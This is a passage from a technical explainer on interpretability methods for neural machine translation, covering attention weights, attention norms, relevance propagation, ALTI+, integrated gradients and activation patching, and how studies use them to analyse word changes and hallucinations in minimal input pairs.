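A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. Attention weights seem to reflect use more directly, because they set how much of each position's vector goes into a state. For a volatile pair, cross-attention is the natural place to start. If the decoder receives the prefix "I am" in both runs, its computations are identical up to the first cross-attention layer, so every difference between the runs enters through cross-attention.

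### Extracting the weights and measuring the shift

The weights to compare are those at the position of "am". A model with six layers and eight heads per layer has 48 sets of cross-attention weights there. The encoder has another 48 heads, each with a separate set of weights for every German token. In the "sehr" pair, the weights for "erleichtert" matter most, because they set how much each neighbouring word contributes to its state.

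Different decoder layers can attend to different source words. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) trained encoder-decoder Transformers to translate German into English and examined the decoder's attention weights. In one example, the decoder had just received "a" and had to produce "student". The early layers gave most weight to "ein", the source of "a", and the later layers to "Schüler", the source of "student". When the decoder receives "am", we should therefore expect the early layers to focus on "bin" and the later ones on "erleichtert". A difference in the early layers may have more to do with "am", which both translations share, than with the word that changed.

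If the edit removes a token, the two sets of weights cover different tokens. One can drop the extra token from the longer set, divide the remaining weights by their sum, and report the dropped weight separately. If a word splits into several subwords, one can add up the weights of its pieces. One late head might look like this (invented numbers, with the full stop and the end marker combined):

| | Ich | bin | erleichtert | und | sehr | bescheiden | Sentence end |
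|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Original run, "sehr" dropped | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.056 | – | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Edited run | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | – | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The total variation distance is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one set into the other:

$$\text{TV}(\alpha,\alpha')=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j|\alpha_j-\alpha'_j|$$

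Here it is 0.23. "Erleichtert" loses most of that weight, and "bescheiden" and the sentence end gain it.

A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_j \alpha_j\log(\alpha_j/\alpha'_j)$. Its value depends on which run comes first, and it can be large even when only a little weight has moved. If a token's weight falls from 0.01 to 0.000001 and one other token gains the difference, the KL divergence is about 0.08. If two tokens with equal weights of 0.5 change to 0.4 and 0.6, it is only 0.02, although ten times as much weight has moved.

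Averaging over heads before comparing the runs can hide a change. If one head moves 0.4 of its weight from "erleichtert" to "bescheiden" and another does the reverse, the average stays the same. But comparing 48 heads separately will turn up some unusual ones by chance. If a head counts as unusual when its shift is larger than in 95% of the control pairs, a stable pair will have two or three unusual heads on average. It helps to choose the heads in advance, or to check whether the same heads stand out in other volatile pairs. As with the hidden states, one should measure the control pairs at a comparable word. For the Ivanov sentence, that means comparing the third word in the 2012–2013 pair with the third word in the 2013–2014 pair.

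The encoder's first layer is the easiest to interpret. The unedited words still have their original input vectors there, apart from any shift in position, so a change in their weights comes directly from the edit. In later layers, the queries and keys of all the words may have changed. For a decoder-only model, the weights to compare are the self-attention weights from the predicting position to the source tokens. Their total is also worth recording because it can differ between the runs.

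### The vectors behind the weights

The weights are only half of what attention computes. The output of one head at one position is

$$y=\sum_j\alpha_j f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the state at source position $j$. The function $f$ turns this state into a value vector and maps it back to the model's full length, so $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the weight $\alpha_j$ actually multiplies.

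Suppose two tokens have the same transformed vector $v$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is $0.9v+0.1v=v$. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the output is still $v$, so nothing that follows in the network changes, even though the total variation between the two sets of weights is 0.8, a very large shift. The lengths of the vectors matter too. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. Someone who looked only at the weights would pick the wrong token as the main contributor.

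For a minimal pair, the difference between the two outputs of a head splits exactly into two parts:

$$y'-y=\sum_j(\alpha'_j-\alpha_j)\,f(x_j)+\sum_j\alpha'_j\,\big(f(x'_j)-f(x_j)\big)$$

The first sum is the effect of the shifted weights, and the second is the effect of the changed vectors. A token missing from the edited run has $\alpha'_j=0$, so it appears only in the first sum. Comparing weights does not measure the second sum. Suppose a head gives "erleichtert" a weight of 0.5 in both runs, but that word's transformed vector moves by 0.4 in a direction that favours "easier". The head's output then moves by 0.2 in that direction.

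This could easily have happened in the "sehr" pair. "Relieved" and "easier" are both translations of "erleichtert", so a decoder would plausibly attend to the same German word in both runs. The choice of sense may depend entirely on the encoder's vector for that word.

### Norms and word alignment

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. They first applied this to BERT, an encoder without a decoder. In one of its heads, the transformed vectors ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66, so the invented example above is plausible. BERT gives high weights to punctuation and to the separator, which marks the boundary between two texts, but the transformed vectors of these tokens tend to be short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. These tokens contributed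 little when Kobayashi and colleagues measured the weighted vector's length.

BERT also reduces the contribution of common words in this way. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. The attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT has no cross-attention, so these results are relevant only to the encoder of a translation model.

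For cross-attention, they turned to word alignment, the task of linking each word of a translation to its source. They ran forced decoding on German sentences and their English translations, linked each English word to the source token with the highest weight or norm, and compared the links with human annotations. The alignment error rate is

$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

where $A$ contains the proposed links, $S$ the links that the annotators were sure about, and $P$ those plus the links they considered possible. If a method proposes ten links, the annotators made ten sure links and no others, and six agree, the error rate is 40%. The table gives means over five training runs:

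| Weights taken when the decoder | Layers | AER, weights | AER, norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| produces the English word | Best layer (4 or 5 for weights, 5 for norms) | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| produces the English word | Mean of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| receives the English word as input | Best layer (2) | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| receives the English word as input | Mean of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |

Norms gave a lower error than weights in every row, and the best result, 25.0, lies between those of two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). The step at which the links were taken mattered more. Taking them at the step that receives a word instead of the step that produces it lowered the error for plain weights by 18 points, while switching from weights to norms lowered it by only 5 to 6 points in the best layers.

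This makes minimal pairs harder to compare, because the two decoders already have different prefixes at the step that receives the changed word. A clean comparison has to use the step before it, where alignments are worse. Picking the layer with the largest norms doesn't help either, since that rule found the best layer for the input word but gave an error rate of 83.0 for the output word.

Norms also don't measure direction. Two contributions of length 1 that point in opposite directions sum to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the vectors from all heads for each source token before taking the norm. To compare a pair of inputs, one should likewise subtract the vectors of the two runs first and compute $\|\alpha'_jf(x'_j)-\alpha_jf(x_j)\|$, because subtracting the two norms would miss a change in direction that left the length the same.

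A low alignment error rate doesn't prove that weights or norms explain the output. Annotators mark which words correspond in meaning, but the model's output may depend on other words. The correct alignment would also be the same for both translations of "erleichtert", so a perfect alignment method would show no difference between the two runs.

### Attention in models that hallucinate

If volatility affects attention, the effect should be easiest to see in hallucinations, its extreme case. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) provoked hallucinations by perturbing the input and then examined the networks. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, which most researchers cite as Lee and colleagues, reports signatures of hallucination both in the attention matrix, which holds the source weights for every output step, and in measures of the decoder's stability.

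*Hallucination*, a summary on a personal website, describes the design. The main model was recurrent, with one layer of LSTM units in the encoder, two in the decoder, and attention between them. The researchers took German sentences that the model translated acceptably and inserted a single token at the beginning, at the end, just before the end, or at a random place in the middle. The tokens were punctuation marks, the 100 most common tokens, the 100 rarest, and 100 from in between. The researchers counted an output as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the translation of the unchanged sentence.

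According to the same summary, this produced hallucinations for 73% of the sentences in the 2016 WMT test set with greedy search and 48% with beam search. Since there were hundreds of tokens and four positions to try, these rates presumably show how often at least one insertion causes a hallucination, so a single random insertion would cause one far less often. A very small Transformer, with two layers and a BLEU score of 17.5, still hallucinated in 15% of cases on average.

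The attention signatures could help detect hallucinations, but they are weak evidence about what starts them. Once the decoder has begun a sentence unrelated to the source, no source word corresponds to what it writes next, so strange attention weights are expected. They could be either a result of the hallucination or its cause. Comparing attention weights at the first step where the outputs diverge, when the prefix is still shared, avoids this problem. The models also differ from current ones, because their recurrent decoders have a single attention layer instead of dozens of cross-attention heads.

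### The dispute over attention as explanation

Much of the wider debate about attention comes from work on classification. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent models with attention to classify texts and answer questions. The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. Keeping the rest of each model fixed, Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same answer, the original weights can't be *the* explanation of that answer.

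Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced these alternative weights, because the search had adjusted them separately for each input. They also found that equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned weights on some of the tasks, so those tasks are of little use for studying attention. They then trained complete models to give predictions similar to an ordinary model's with different attention weights. To test the weights, they froze them and put them into a simpler network that processed every word separately. The ordinary model's weights helped this network more than those of the models trained to differ. In their view, attention can provide a plausible explanation without providing the only one.

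For a minimal pair, the first paper's result means that a large difference in weights need not change the output, as in the calculation with two equal vectors. The objection about artificial weights is weaker here, because the trained model produced both sets of weights. Neither paper tested translation, where a model chooses each output word in turn and can use the words it has already produced.

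In translation, the effect of altering attention weights depends on the kind of word. In one German–English test, models with altered attention still produced 68% of the function words, such as articles and prepositions, but only 21% of the content words. This is probably because a decoder can often predict an article from the words it has already produced, but needs the source sentence to predict the noun that follows. The result also suggests that cross-attention matters for a word like "relieved", though the test altered the weights far more drastically than removing "sehr" from the input would.

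Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) concluded in their title that attention weights in translation Transformers "fail aligning words between sequences but largely explain model predictions". *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) summarises one of the earlier paper's findings, that weight on the end of the source sentence tends to rise when the next token depends mainly on the translation so far. Such weights are wrong as an alignment but still informative about the model. So the shift towards the sentence end in the invented table shouldn't be read as the decoder taking its next word from there.

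### Giving one model's attention to another

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, March 2026) extends to translation the idea of testing attention weights in a second network. It compares eight methods of computing an attribution map, a table that scores how important each source token was for each token of the translation. One method averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. The maps came from two trained encoder-decoders, Marian-MT with 74 million parameters and mBART with 610 million.

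The researchers then trained new "student" models of Marian-MT's size on 220,000 sentence pairs per language pair. They combined each map with the student's attention scores, before the softmax, by adding, averaging, multiplying or replacing the scores outright. With attention maps from Marian-MT, the German–English students reached the following BLEU scores, compared with 25.8 for a student without maps:

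| Where the map went | Add | Average | Multiply | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 40.5 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 40.2 |
| Cross-attention | 16.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 15.7 |

The gains in the encoder are so large because the maps contain part of the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the correct translation and also supplied them during testing. Each map has one column for every token of the translation, so the model can get the translation's length and much of its word order from it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank the attribution methods. The content of the maps did matter, since random maps lowered the score to 23.0 and roughly diagonal ones to 21.6.

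In cross-attention, guidance rarely helped with any of the methods. The largest gain was 4.7 BLEU, for French–English. Replacing the scores was especially harmful, and for Arabic–English it lowered BLEU by 26 to 27 points with six of the eight methods. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student's output drifts away from the correct translation, while the map stays tied to the correct one. The map's third column would then guide the student's third word even if the earlier words already differ from the correct translation. Forced decoding could test this, because it prevents the drift.

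The scaling of the maps may add to the damage, because all their scores lie between 0 and 1. In a sentence of 20 tokens, a token that scores 1 while the other 19 score 0 receives a weight of only $e/(e+19)$, or 0.13, so a head with replaced scores can't concentrate on one word. But scaling can't be the whole explanation, because replacement with saliency maps, which use the size of gradients, lowered the Arabic–English student's result by only 0.8 points under the same limit.

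An attribution is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. To get closer to testing faithfulness, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained student models to reproduce Marian-MT's own translations instead of human ones. With attention maps multiplied into the encoder, the German–English score rose from 54.6 to 75.4, so the maps contain a lot of information about the text that Marian-MT produced. But a map can help a student reconstruct a text without showing how Marian-MT produced it. An alignment drawn by a bilingual person would probably help too, although it has no connection with Marian-MT's computation. The poor results in cross-attention aren't evidence against faithfulness either, because they depend on how a different model uses a fixed map.

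mBART's attention maps put most of their weight on the last source token. The best German–English student scored 39.0 with these maps and 51.4 with value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the resulting state changes direction. For Marian-MT, the score was 45.8 with either method. This is consistent with attention weights being misleading mainly when they concentrate on an uninformative token.

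Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the maps. Across the attribution methods, the students' BLEU scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with how well this network recovered the three highest-scoring source tokens, but only weakly and inconsistently with the KL divergence. The correlations are rough because they come from only eight methods, and predicting a student's score isn't the same task as explaining a changed word. Still, they are a reason to record each run's highest-weighted tokens as well as the overall distance.

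### What a difference in attention can support

Suppose that at "am", a late head gives less weight to "erleichtert" and more to "bescheiden" in the edited run, and that no control pair has a shift this large. The shift shows where the decoder could have received different information in the two runs. If the weighted vectors also differ, the information it received from those positions did change.

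Attention weights apply to positions, though, and the encoder output at each position also contains information from other words. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that in a six-layer German–English Transformer, only 41% of the input contribution to an encoder output comes from the token at the same position. Attention to the position of "bescheiden" can therefore bring in information about "sehr" or "erleichtert", so a small weight on "sehr" doesn't show that the decoder ignored that word.

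The shift in attention weights may not have caused the change from "relieved" to "easier". Later layers may cancel its effect, or the weights may have shifted only because an earlier layer had already changed the decoder's state. The different value vectors might also have changed the word even with the original weights. Testing whether the shift mattered requires an intervention, such as putting the original run's weights into the edited run, keeping the edited run's value vectors, and checking whether "relieved" comes back.

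## Measuring how much each source word contributes

Attribution methods try to avoid the limits of attention weights by dividing credit for the whole prediction among the input tokens. For an encoder-decoder, these are the source tokens and the tokens of the decoder's prefix. The source contribution is the share that goes to the source tokens. If this share fell sharply in the edited run, the decoder would be relying more on the text it had already generated and less on the German sentence.

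### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of the chosen word and works backwards. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to translation Transformers. The method treats the word's logit as a total relevance of 1. Each number in a layer then hands its relevance down to the numbers that produced it, and the amounts it hands down add up to what it received. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer:

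$$\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=1$$

For an ordinary layer, the division follows the size of each input's contribution. If $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ adds to number $j$ in the layer above, then, leaving out constant terms,

$$R_i^{(l)}=\sum_j \frac{\max(0,z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,z_{kj})}\,R_j^{(l+1)}$$

If a number with a relevance of 0.6 is the sum of 3, 1 and −2, the first input receives 0.45, the second 0.15 and the third nothing, although the third halved the result from 4 to 2. Voita and colleagues also tried giving negative contributions equal weight, but rejected this because the resulting maps did not look reasonable. Their choice of rule therefore depended partly on what they expected an explanation to look like.

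Softmax, normalisation and residual connections don't fit this formula, so Voita and colleagues approximate them with a first-order Taylor expansion around the zero vector and spread its constant term equally over the inputs. This linear approximation can be inaccurate because the inputs are far from zero.

In each decoder layer, cross-attention passes some of the relevance to the encoder, and the rest continues down towards the prefix. At the end, the shares of the source tokens $x_i$ and the prefix tokens $y_j$ at output step $t$ satisfy

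$$\sum_i R_t(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}R_t(y_j)=1$$

The first output word has no prefix, so the source's contribution to it is always 1. For the third word, which follows "I am", the German sentence might contribute 0.8 and "I am" 0.2.

In an English–French Transformer trained on 1 million sentence pairs, the source contribution fell as the translation got longer and dropped steeply at the final token. A low value is therefore informative only when compared with the value at the same output position in another run. The measure responded sensibly to changes in training. When Voita and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens in the training translations with random ones, the model relied more on the source. When they corrupted the source sentences instead and gave the decoder unrelated prefixes, the model relied more on the prefix.

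### Following the mixture forward

ALTI+, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, works in the other direction. It uses the fact that one can write the output $o$ of an attention block, including the residual connection and normalisation, as a sum of one vector $T_j$ per input token plus a constant. A token's contribution is large if its vector lies close to the whole sum:

$$c_j=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\|o\|_1-\|o-T_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\|o\|_1-\|o-T_k\|_1\big)}$$

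where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $o=(3,1)$ is the sum of $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the distances are 1 and 3, and the tokens get 75% and 25%. If it is the sum of $(5,1)$ and $(-2,0)$, they get 100% and 0%. Like the LRP rule above, ALTI+ gives no credit to a token that pulls against the result.

The method then multiplies the contributions along each path through the network and adds up the products. In a simplified example with two decoder layers, the first layer takes 40% of its information from the source at every position, and the second takes 30% directly from the source. The second layer's other 70% comes from decoder states that are already 40% source, so the total source contribution is $0.3+0.7\times0.4=0.58$, which leaves 0.42 for the prefix.

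This assumes that the contributions in a state keep their proportions when a later layer uses that state. The layer could instead use a small part of the state and discard the rest. ALTI+ also leaves out the decoder's feed-forward networks and the final step from the hidden state to the word scores, so it produces only one set of shares per output position, which would be the same for "relieved" and "easier".

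LRP can explain either word, but Voita and colleagues apply it to the highest-scoring one. In a volatile pair, that would be "relieved" in the original run and "easier" in the edited run, so the shares could differ simply because they explain different words. Explaining the same word in both runs is better, but the shares are still a coarse measure when two words nearly tie. In the invented logits for the "sehr" pair, LRP would divide a score of 19.30, while the choice depended on a shift of 0.15, less than 1% of that score.

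A third method measures sensitivity instead of shares. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) repeatedly add random noise to the input vectors of the source tokens, keeping the prefix fixed, and measure how much the probability of the output word varies. They then do the same for the prefix. Sensitivity is closer to volatility than shares are, although random noise differs from a real edit.

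### Hallucinations compared with good translations of nearly the same input

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) applied LRP to paired inputs. They trained a standard-size Transformer on 18 million English–Chinese sentence pairs. They then edited the English in 50,000 of those pairs by deleting letters at random to misspell words, capitalising the first letter of random words, or inserting a token at the beginning.

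They then selected edits that turned an acceptable translation into a hallucination. The original translation had to score more than 30 BLEU against the reference, and the new one less than 3 against the original translation. They excluded outputs that copied the English input. This left 623 pairs from misspelling, 270 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion. In one pair, removing a few letters from a sentence about an organisation called Republicans Abroad changed its translation into a notice that administrators may delete comments. That sentence contained five misspellings, so not all of these pairs are strictly minimal.

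Xu and colleagues tested three hypotheses, two of which came from earlier work:

| Hypothesis | What should happen in a hallucination | Result with LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Low source contribution | The source's share falls and the prefix's rises | Not supported: the source's share was about 0.1 higher |
| Local source contribution | A few source tokens supply most of the contribution | Supported |
| Static source contribution | The same source tokens contribute at every output step | Supported |

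The decoder was therefore still using the source in these hallucinations, but it kept drawing on the same few words, mostly at the beginning of the sentence. This was true even for misspellings and capitalisation changes, which could occur anywhere in the sentence. In the good translations, the contributions were higher towards the end of the source.

### Computing staticity

To measure how little the contributions change, Xu and colleagues divide the output into segments of $k$ tokens and average the source contributions within each segment. They then compute the cosine similarity between neighbouring segments and average the results. This table shows two invented translations with three source tokens, four output steps and $k=2$:

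| Output step | Good translation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Mean of steps 1–2 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) |
| Mean of steps 3–4 | (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) | (0.65, 0.15, 0.20) |
| Staticity | 0.42 | 0.98 |

In the good translation, the contributions move from the first source word to the last, while in the hallucination they stay on the first. Staticity is based on cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length, so it isn't affected by the total size of the source contribution.

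Xu and colleagues take the highest value for segments of one to three tokens. The longer segments matter when the output repeats itself. If the decoder alternates between two source words, neighbouring steps look completely different, but neighbouring two-step averages are identical.

### Where attention and relevance disagree

Xu and colleagues computed the same statistics from attention weights and separated repetitive hallucinations from fluent ones. The values below are the average differences between hallucinations and good translations, in standard deviations:

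| Statistic | Hallucinations | Attention | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens with a high contribution | Repetitive | −1.03 | −1.05 |
| | Fluent | +0.51 | −1.13 |
| Staticity | Repetitive | +1.92 | +3.16 |
| | Fluent | −1.10 | +2.16 |

The two methods agree on repetitive hallucinations, but their results for fluent ones have opposite signs. According to the attention weights, the decoder moved around the source more than in a good translation (−1.10), while according to LRP it moved around much less (+2.16). The effect sizes for the share of source tokens with a "high" contribution are probably too large, because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold for "high" separately for each method to maximise the difference.

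Both results could be accurate, because attention weights apply to encoder positions while LRP traces contributions back to the input tokens. If the states at many positions all contained information from the same few words, the decoder could attend to a new position at each step and still receive much the same information. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Still, the disagreement shows that someone who looked only at attention in a fluent hallucination could draw the wrong conclusion about which source words mattered, or at least the opposite conclusion from the one LRP supports.

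### Detecting hallucinations from these patterns

Xu and colleagues found these patterns in hallucinations they had provoked by editing sentences, so they checked whether the patterns also occur without edits. They trained a small classifier on about 1,000 translations of original and edited sentences. Its nine inputs were staticity values and the contributions of the first and last source tokens. They tested it on unedited sentences from EU legislation for German–English and TED talks for English–Chinese, with labels from bilingual annotators.

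The table gives each detector's area under the curve (AUC), which is the percentage chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen translation that isn't a hallucination. Random guessing would score 50.

| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| LRP patterns | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same patterns from attention | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| COMET-QE, which estimates quality without a reference | 82.4 | 89.4 |
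| LASER, which compares the meanings of source and translation | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R, a large model trained on artificial hallucinations | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| The translation model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

Most of the LRP detector's success came from staticity. Removing staticity lowered the AUC to 76.6 and 80.0, while removing the contributions of the first and last tokens left it almost unchanged (92.7 and 96.1). This supports the static hypothesis for hallucinations that were not deliberately induced. It doesn't prove that LRP shows what the network computed, because a pattern can be useful for detection without being an accurate explanation.

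The test covered only detached hallucinations, in which large parts of the output are unrelated to the source. These made up 45% of the German–English test set and 27% of the English–Chinese one, far more than in ordinary use. On the German–English set, the detector found 76% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 9% of the other translations. At the same rates, if only 1 translation in 100 were a hallucination, about 8% of the translations it flagged would be hallucinations. The real figure might be higher, because Xu and colleagues selected most of the test translations for their low automatic scores, which makes them harder to tell apart than ordinary translations.

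They also ran a small test under more realistic conditions, with 10,000 English news sentences. Of the 20 translations that the LRP detector ranked as most suspicious, nine were hallucinations. When the LRP and LASER detectors were each set to flag 1% of the sentences, nine translations were flagged by both, and eight of those were hallucinations.

### Does the source lose influence?

The higher source contribution in these hallucinations conflicts with earlier results. Voita and colleagues replaced the decoder's prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence, and the source contribution dropped at every position, even after a single random token. It dropped least in a model trained with the objective that Wang and Sennrich used to reduce hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues inserted the token for unknown words into the prefix of a German–English model and kept the cases where the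 translation's score fell from at least 20 BLEU to at most 3. Using ALTI+, they also found that the source contribution dropped.

Both experiments altered the output prefix, while Xu and colleagues edited the source and let the decoder write its own prefix. This difference could explain much of the conflict. When the prefix contains half of an unrelated sentence, the decoder has to either continue that sentence or abandon it, and it needs little from the source to continue. A low source contribution here doesn't show how the decoder would come to write such a prefix on its own.

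However, altered prefixes can't be the whole explanation. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used low source contribution to detect hallucinations that had not been artificially provoked, and reports that this doubled detection accuracy for the most severe ones. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the scores in that paper were based on ALTI+, so the choice of attribution method may matter. The output position may also matter, since Xu and colleagues analysed only the first 15 output tokens. Computing LRP and ALTI+ on the same hallucinations would help separate these explanations.

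The source contribution also varies for reasons unrelated to errors. In a multilingual encoder-decoder with 418 million parameters, Ferrando and colleagues found that the source contributed much less to translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suspect the model is more likely to generate text disconnected from the source when its training data contained little of the target language, but say this needs more research.

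### The end-of-sentence token

Another early idea was that a decoder hallucinates when it puts most of its attention on the source's end-of-sentence token, which carries little information about the sentence. Lee and colleagues' studies of provoked hallucinations contributed to this view.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested it on ordinary text. They trained a standard-size German–English Transformer, translated about 1.3 million clean sentences it had not seen, and applied a range of hallucination detectors. From the worst-scoring translations for each detector, they selected 3,415 for professional translators to annotate. Of these, 294 were hallucinations, 1,073 had less severe errors and 2,048 were correct.

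Almost all the translations that the detector flagged for heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token were correct. Using LRP, Xu and colleagues also found no support for the idea that heavy reliance on this token is a sign of hallucination. The token supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in good translations.

Ferrando and colleagues explain attention to the end-of-sentence token as a way for the decoder to take in almost nothing from the source, since the token's value vectors have a length close to zero. A decoder needs to do this regularly, for example when it completes a word it has already begun. In almost every decoder layer they examined, more attention to this token went along with a larger contribution from the residual connection, which carries information from the prefix.

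The two attribution methods also disagree about the end-of-sentence token. In the 30-token sentences that Xu and colleagues analysed, its 11% contribution is about three times an equal share, and Voita and colleagues likewise found that it contributed more than any other source token. But in an example from Ferrando and colleagues, its contribution to a decoder layer was almost zero. This difference is a reason to check a surprising result with a second method, though it isn't a strict contradiction, because one method traces the whole prediction and the other result concerns a single layer.

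Another attention pattern worked better. Guerreiro and colleagues counted the source words that received a total attention of less than 0.2 over the whole translation. Many such words were a fairly good sign of a hallucination, which fits the finding that hallucinations draw on only a few source tokens. But the best detector that needed no reference translation was simply the model's average log-probability per output token:

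$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $L$ is the length of the translation. It also caught nearly all the hallucinations that the attention pattern caught. In the test by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the model's probability was no better than guessing. They used texts from unfamiliar fields, where a correct translation with rare words can have a low probability too. Guerreiro and colleagues used text similar to the training data. Their annotated translations all came from the detectors' own lists, however, so hallucinations that every detector missed don't count against any of them.

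Many of these hallucinations were unstable. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low probability and generated ten alternatives for each while randomly switching off parts of the network. When they used COMET-QE to choose the best alternative, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. In most cases, the model could translate the sentence, and a small disturbance to the network was enough to produce a better translation.

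### Attribution for a single changed word

These studies compare good translations with extreme failures, so the same patterns may not mark a changed tense or a swapped word. Staticity would change little if the contributions changed at only one step. With one-token segments, a 25-token translation has 24 comparisons between neighbouring steps, and such a change would affect at most two of them, moving the average by no more than about 0.08. The source contribution at the first divergence step may also stay the same, since "relieved" and "easier" both depend on "erleichtert".

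Work since 2025 hasn't closed this gap. The comparison of attribution methods by Nourbakhsh and colleagues does not include LRP or ALTI+. Of the eight methods it covers, the gradient-based ones helped the student models least. With Marian-MT's maps multiplied into the encoder, they gave 29.1 to 37.7 BLEU for German–English, compared with 45.8 for attention and value zeroing. But a student's score doesn't reliably show which method best explains the effect of changing a single word.

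*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a more direct standard, the effect of removing part of the input. Its method for language models, AT2, learns how much weight to give each attention head so that the combined attention weights predict this effect. The paper reports that AT2 matches the quality of methods that need much more computation. A minimal pair allows the same kind of check without training. If deleting "sehr" greatly changes the lead of "relieved" over "easier", an attribution method that assigns "sehr" no influence on that lead is wrong about this sentence.

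One of the gradient-based methods, integrated gradients, can be adapted to explain the difference between two runs. It compares an input with a reference, usually a vector of zeros, and adds up the gradients along a straight line between them. For a minimal pair, the other run can serve as the reference. Let $m$ be the lead of "relieved", and let $e_j$ and $e'_j$ be the encoder's final states for source token $j$ in the original and edited runs. Token $j$ then receives

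$$A_j=(e'_j-e_j)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_j}m\big(e+s\,(e'-e)\big)\,ds,\qquad \sum_jA_j=m(e')-m(e)$$

The amounts add up to exactly the shift in the lead if both decoders have the same prefix and both inputs have the same number of tokens. In an invented example, replacing "sehr" with another adverb shifts the lead by −0.15, with −0.11 coming from "erleichtert", −0.03 from the adverb and −0.01 from the other tokens. Most of the shift would then reach the decoder through the state of "erleichtert", even though that word is the same in both inputs.

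The calculation has to start from the encoder's final states because, at the input layer, only the edited word's vector differs between the runs, so that word would receive the entire shift in every pair. The straight line between the two runs' states passes through mixtures that the encoder may never produce. The division among the tokens can therefore depend on how the decoder responds to those mixtures, even though the total is exact.

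## Swapping internal states between the two runs to test a cause

Activation patching copies a vector from one run into the other, and the model then computes everything that follows. If "relieved" becomes more likely than "easier", the copied vector was enough to reverse the choice. Unlike integrated gradients, activation patching uses only states that occurred in one of the two runs.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the method into three runs. The first processes the original input and saves the model's internal vectors. The second processes the edited input. The third processes the edited input again, but replaces one internal vector with the corresponding vector saved from the first run. The paper studies decoder-only models, but the same three runs can also be used with an encoder-decoder.

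### Patching an encoder-decoder

Suppose that the edit replaces "sehr" with "ziemlich" ("fairly"), that both adverbs are single tokens, and that the output again changes from "relieved" to "easier". Both decoders receive the prefix "I am" and have to produce the first word that differs. One then copies vectors from the original run into the edited run in this order:

1. the encoder state of the adverb, one layer at a time
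2. the encoder states of the other German words, starting with "erleichtert"
3. the output of cross-attention at "am", first for whole decoder layers and then for single heads
4. the decoder's hidden state at "am" after each layer

After each patch, one reads off the lead of "relieved" over "easier". Recovery measures how far the patch has moved this lead back to its value in the original run:

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{edited}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{edited}}}$$

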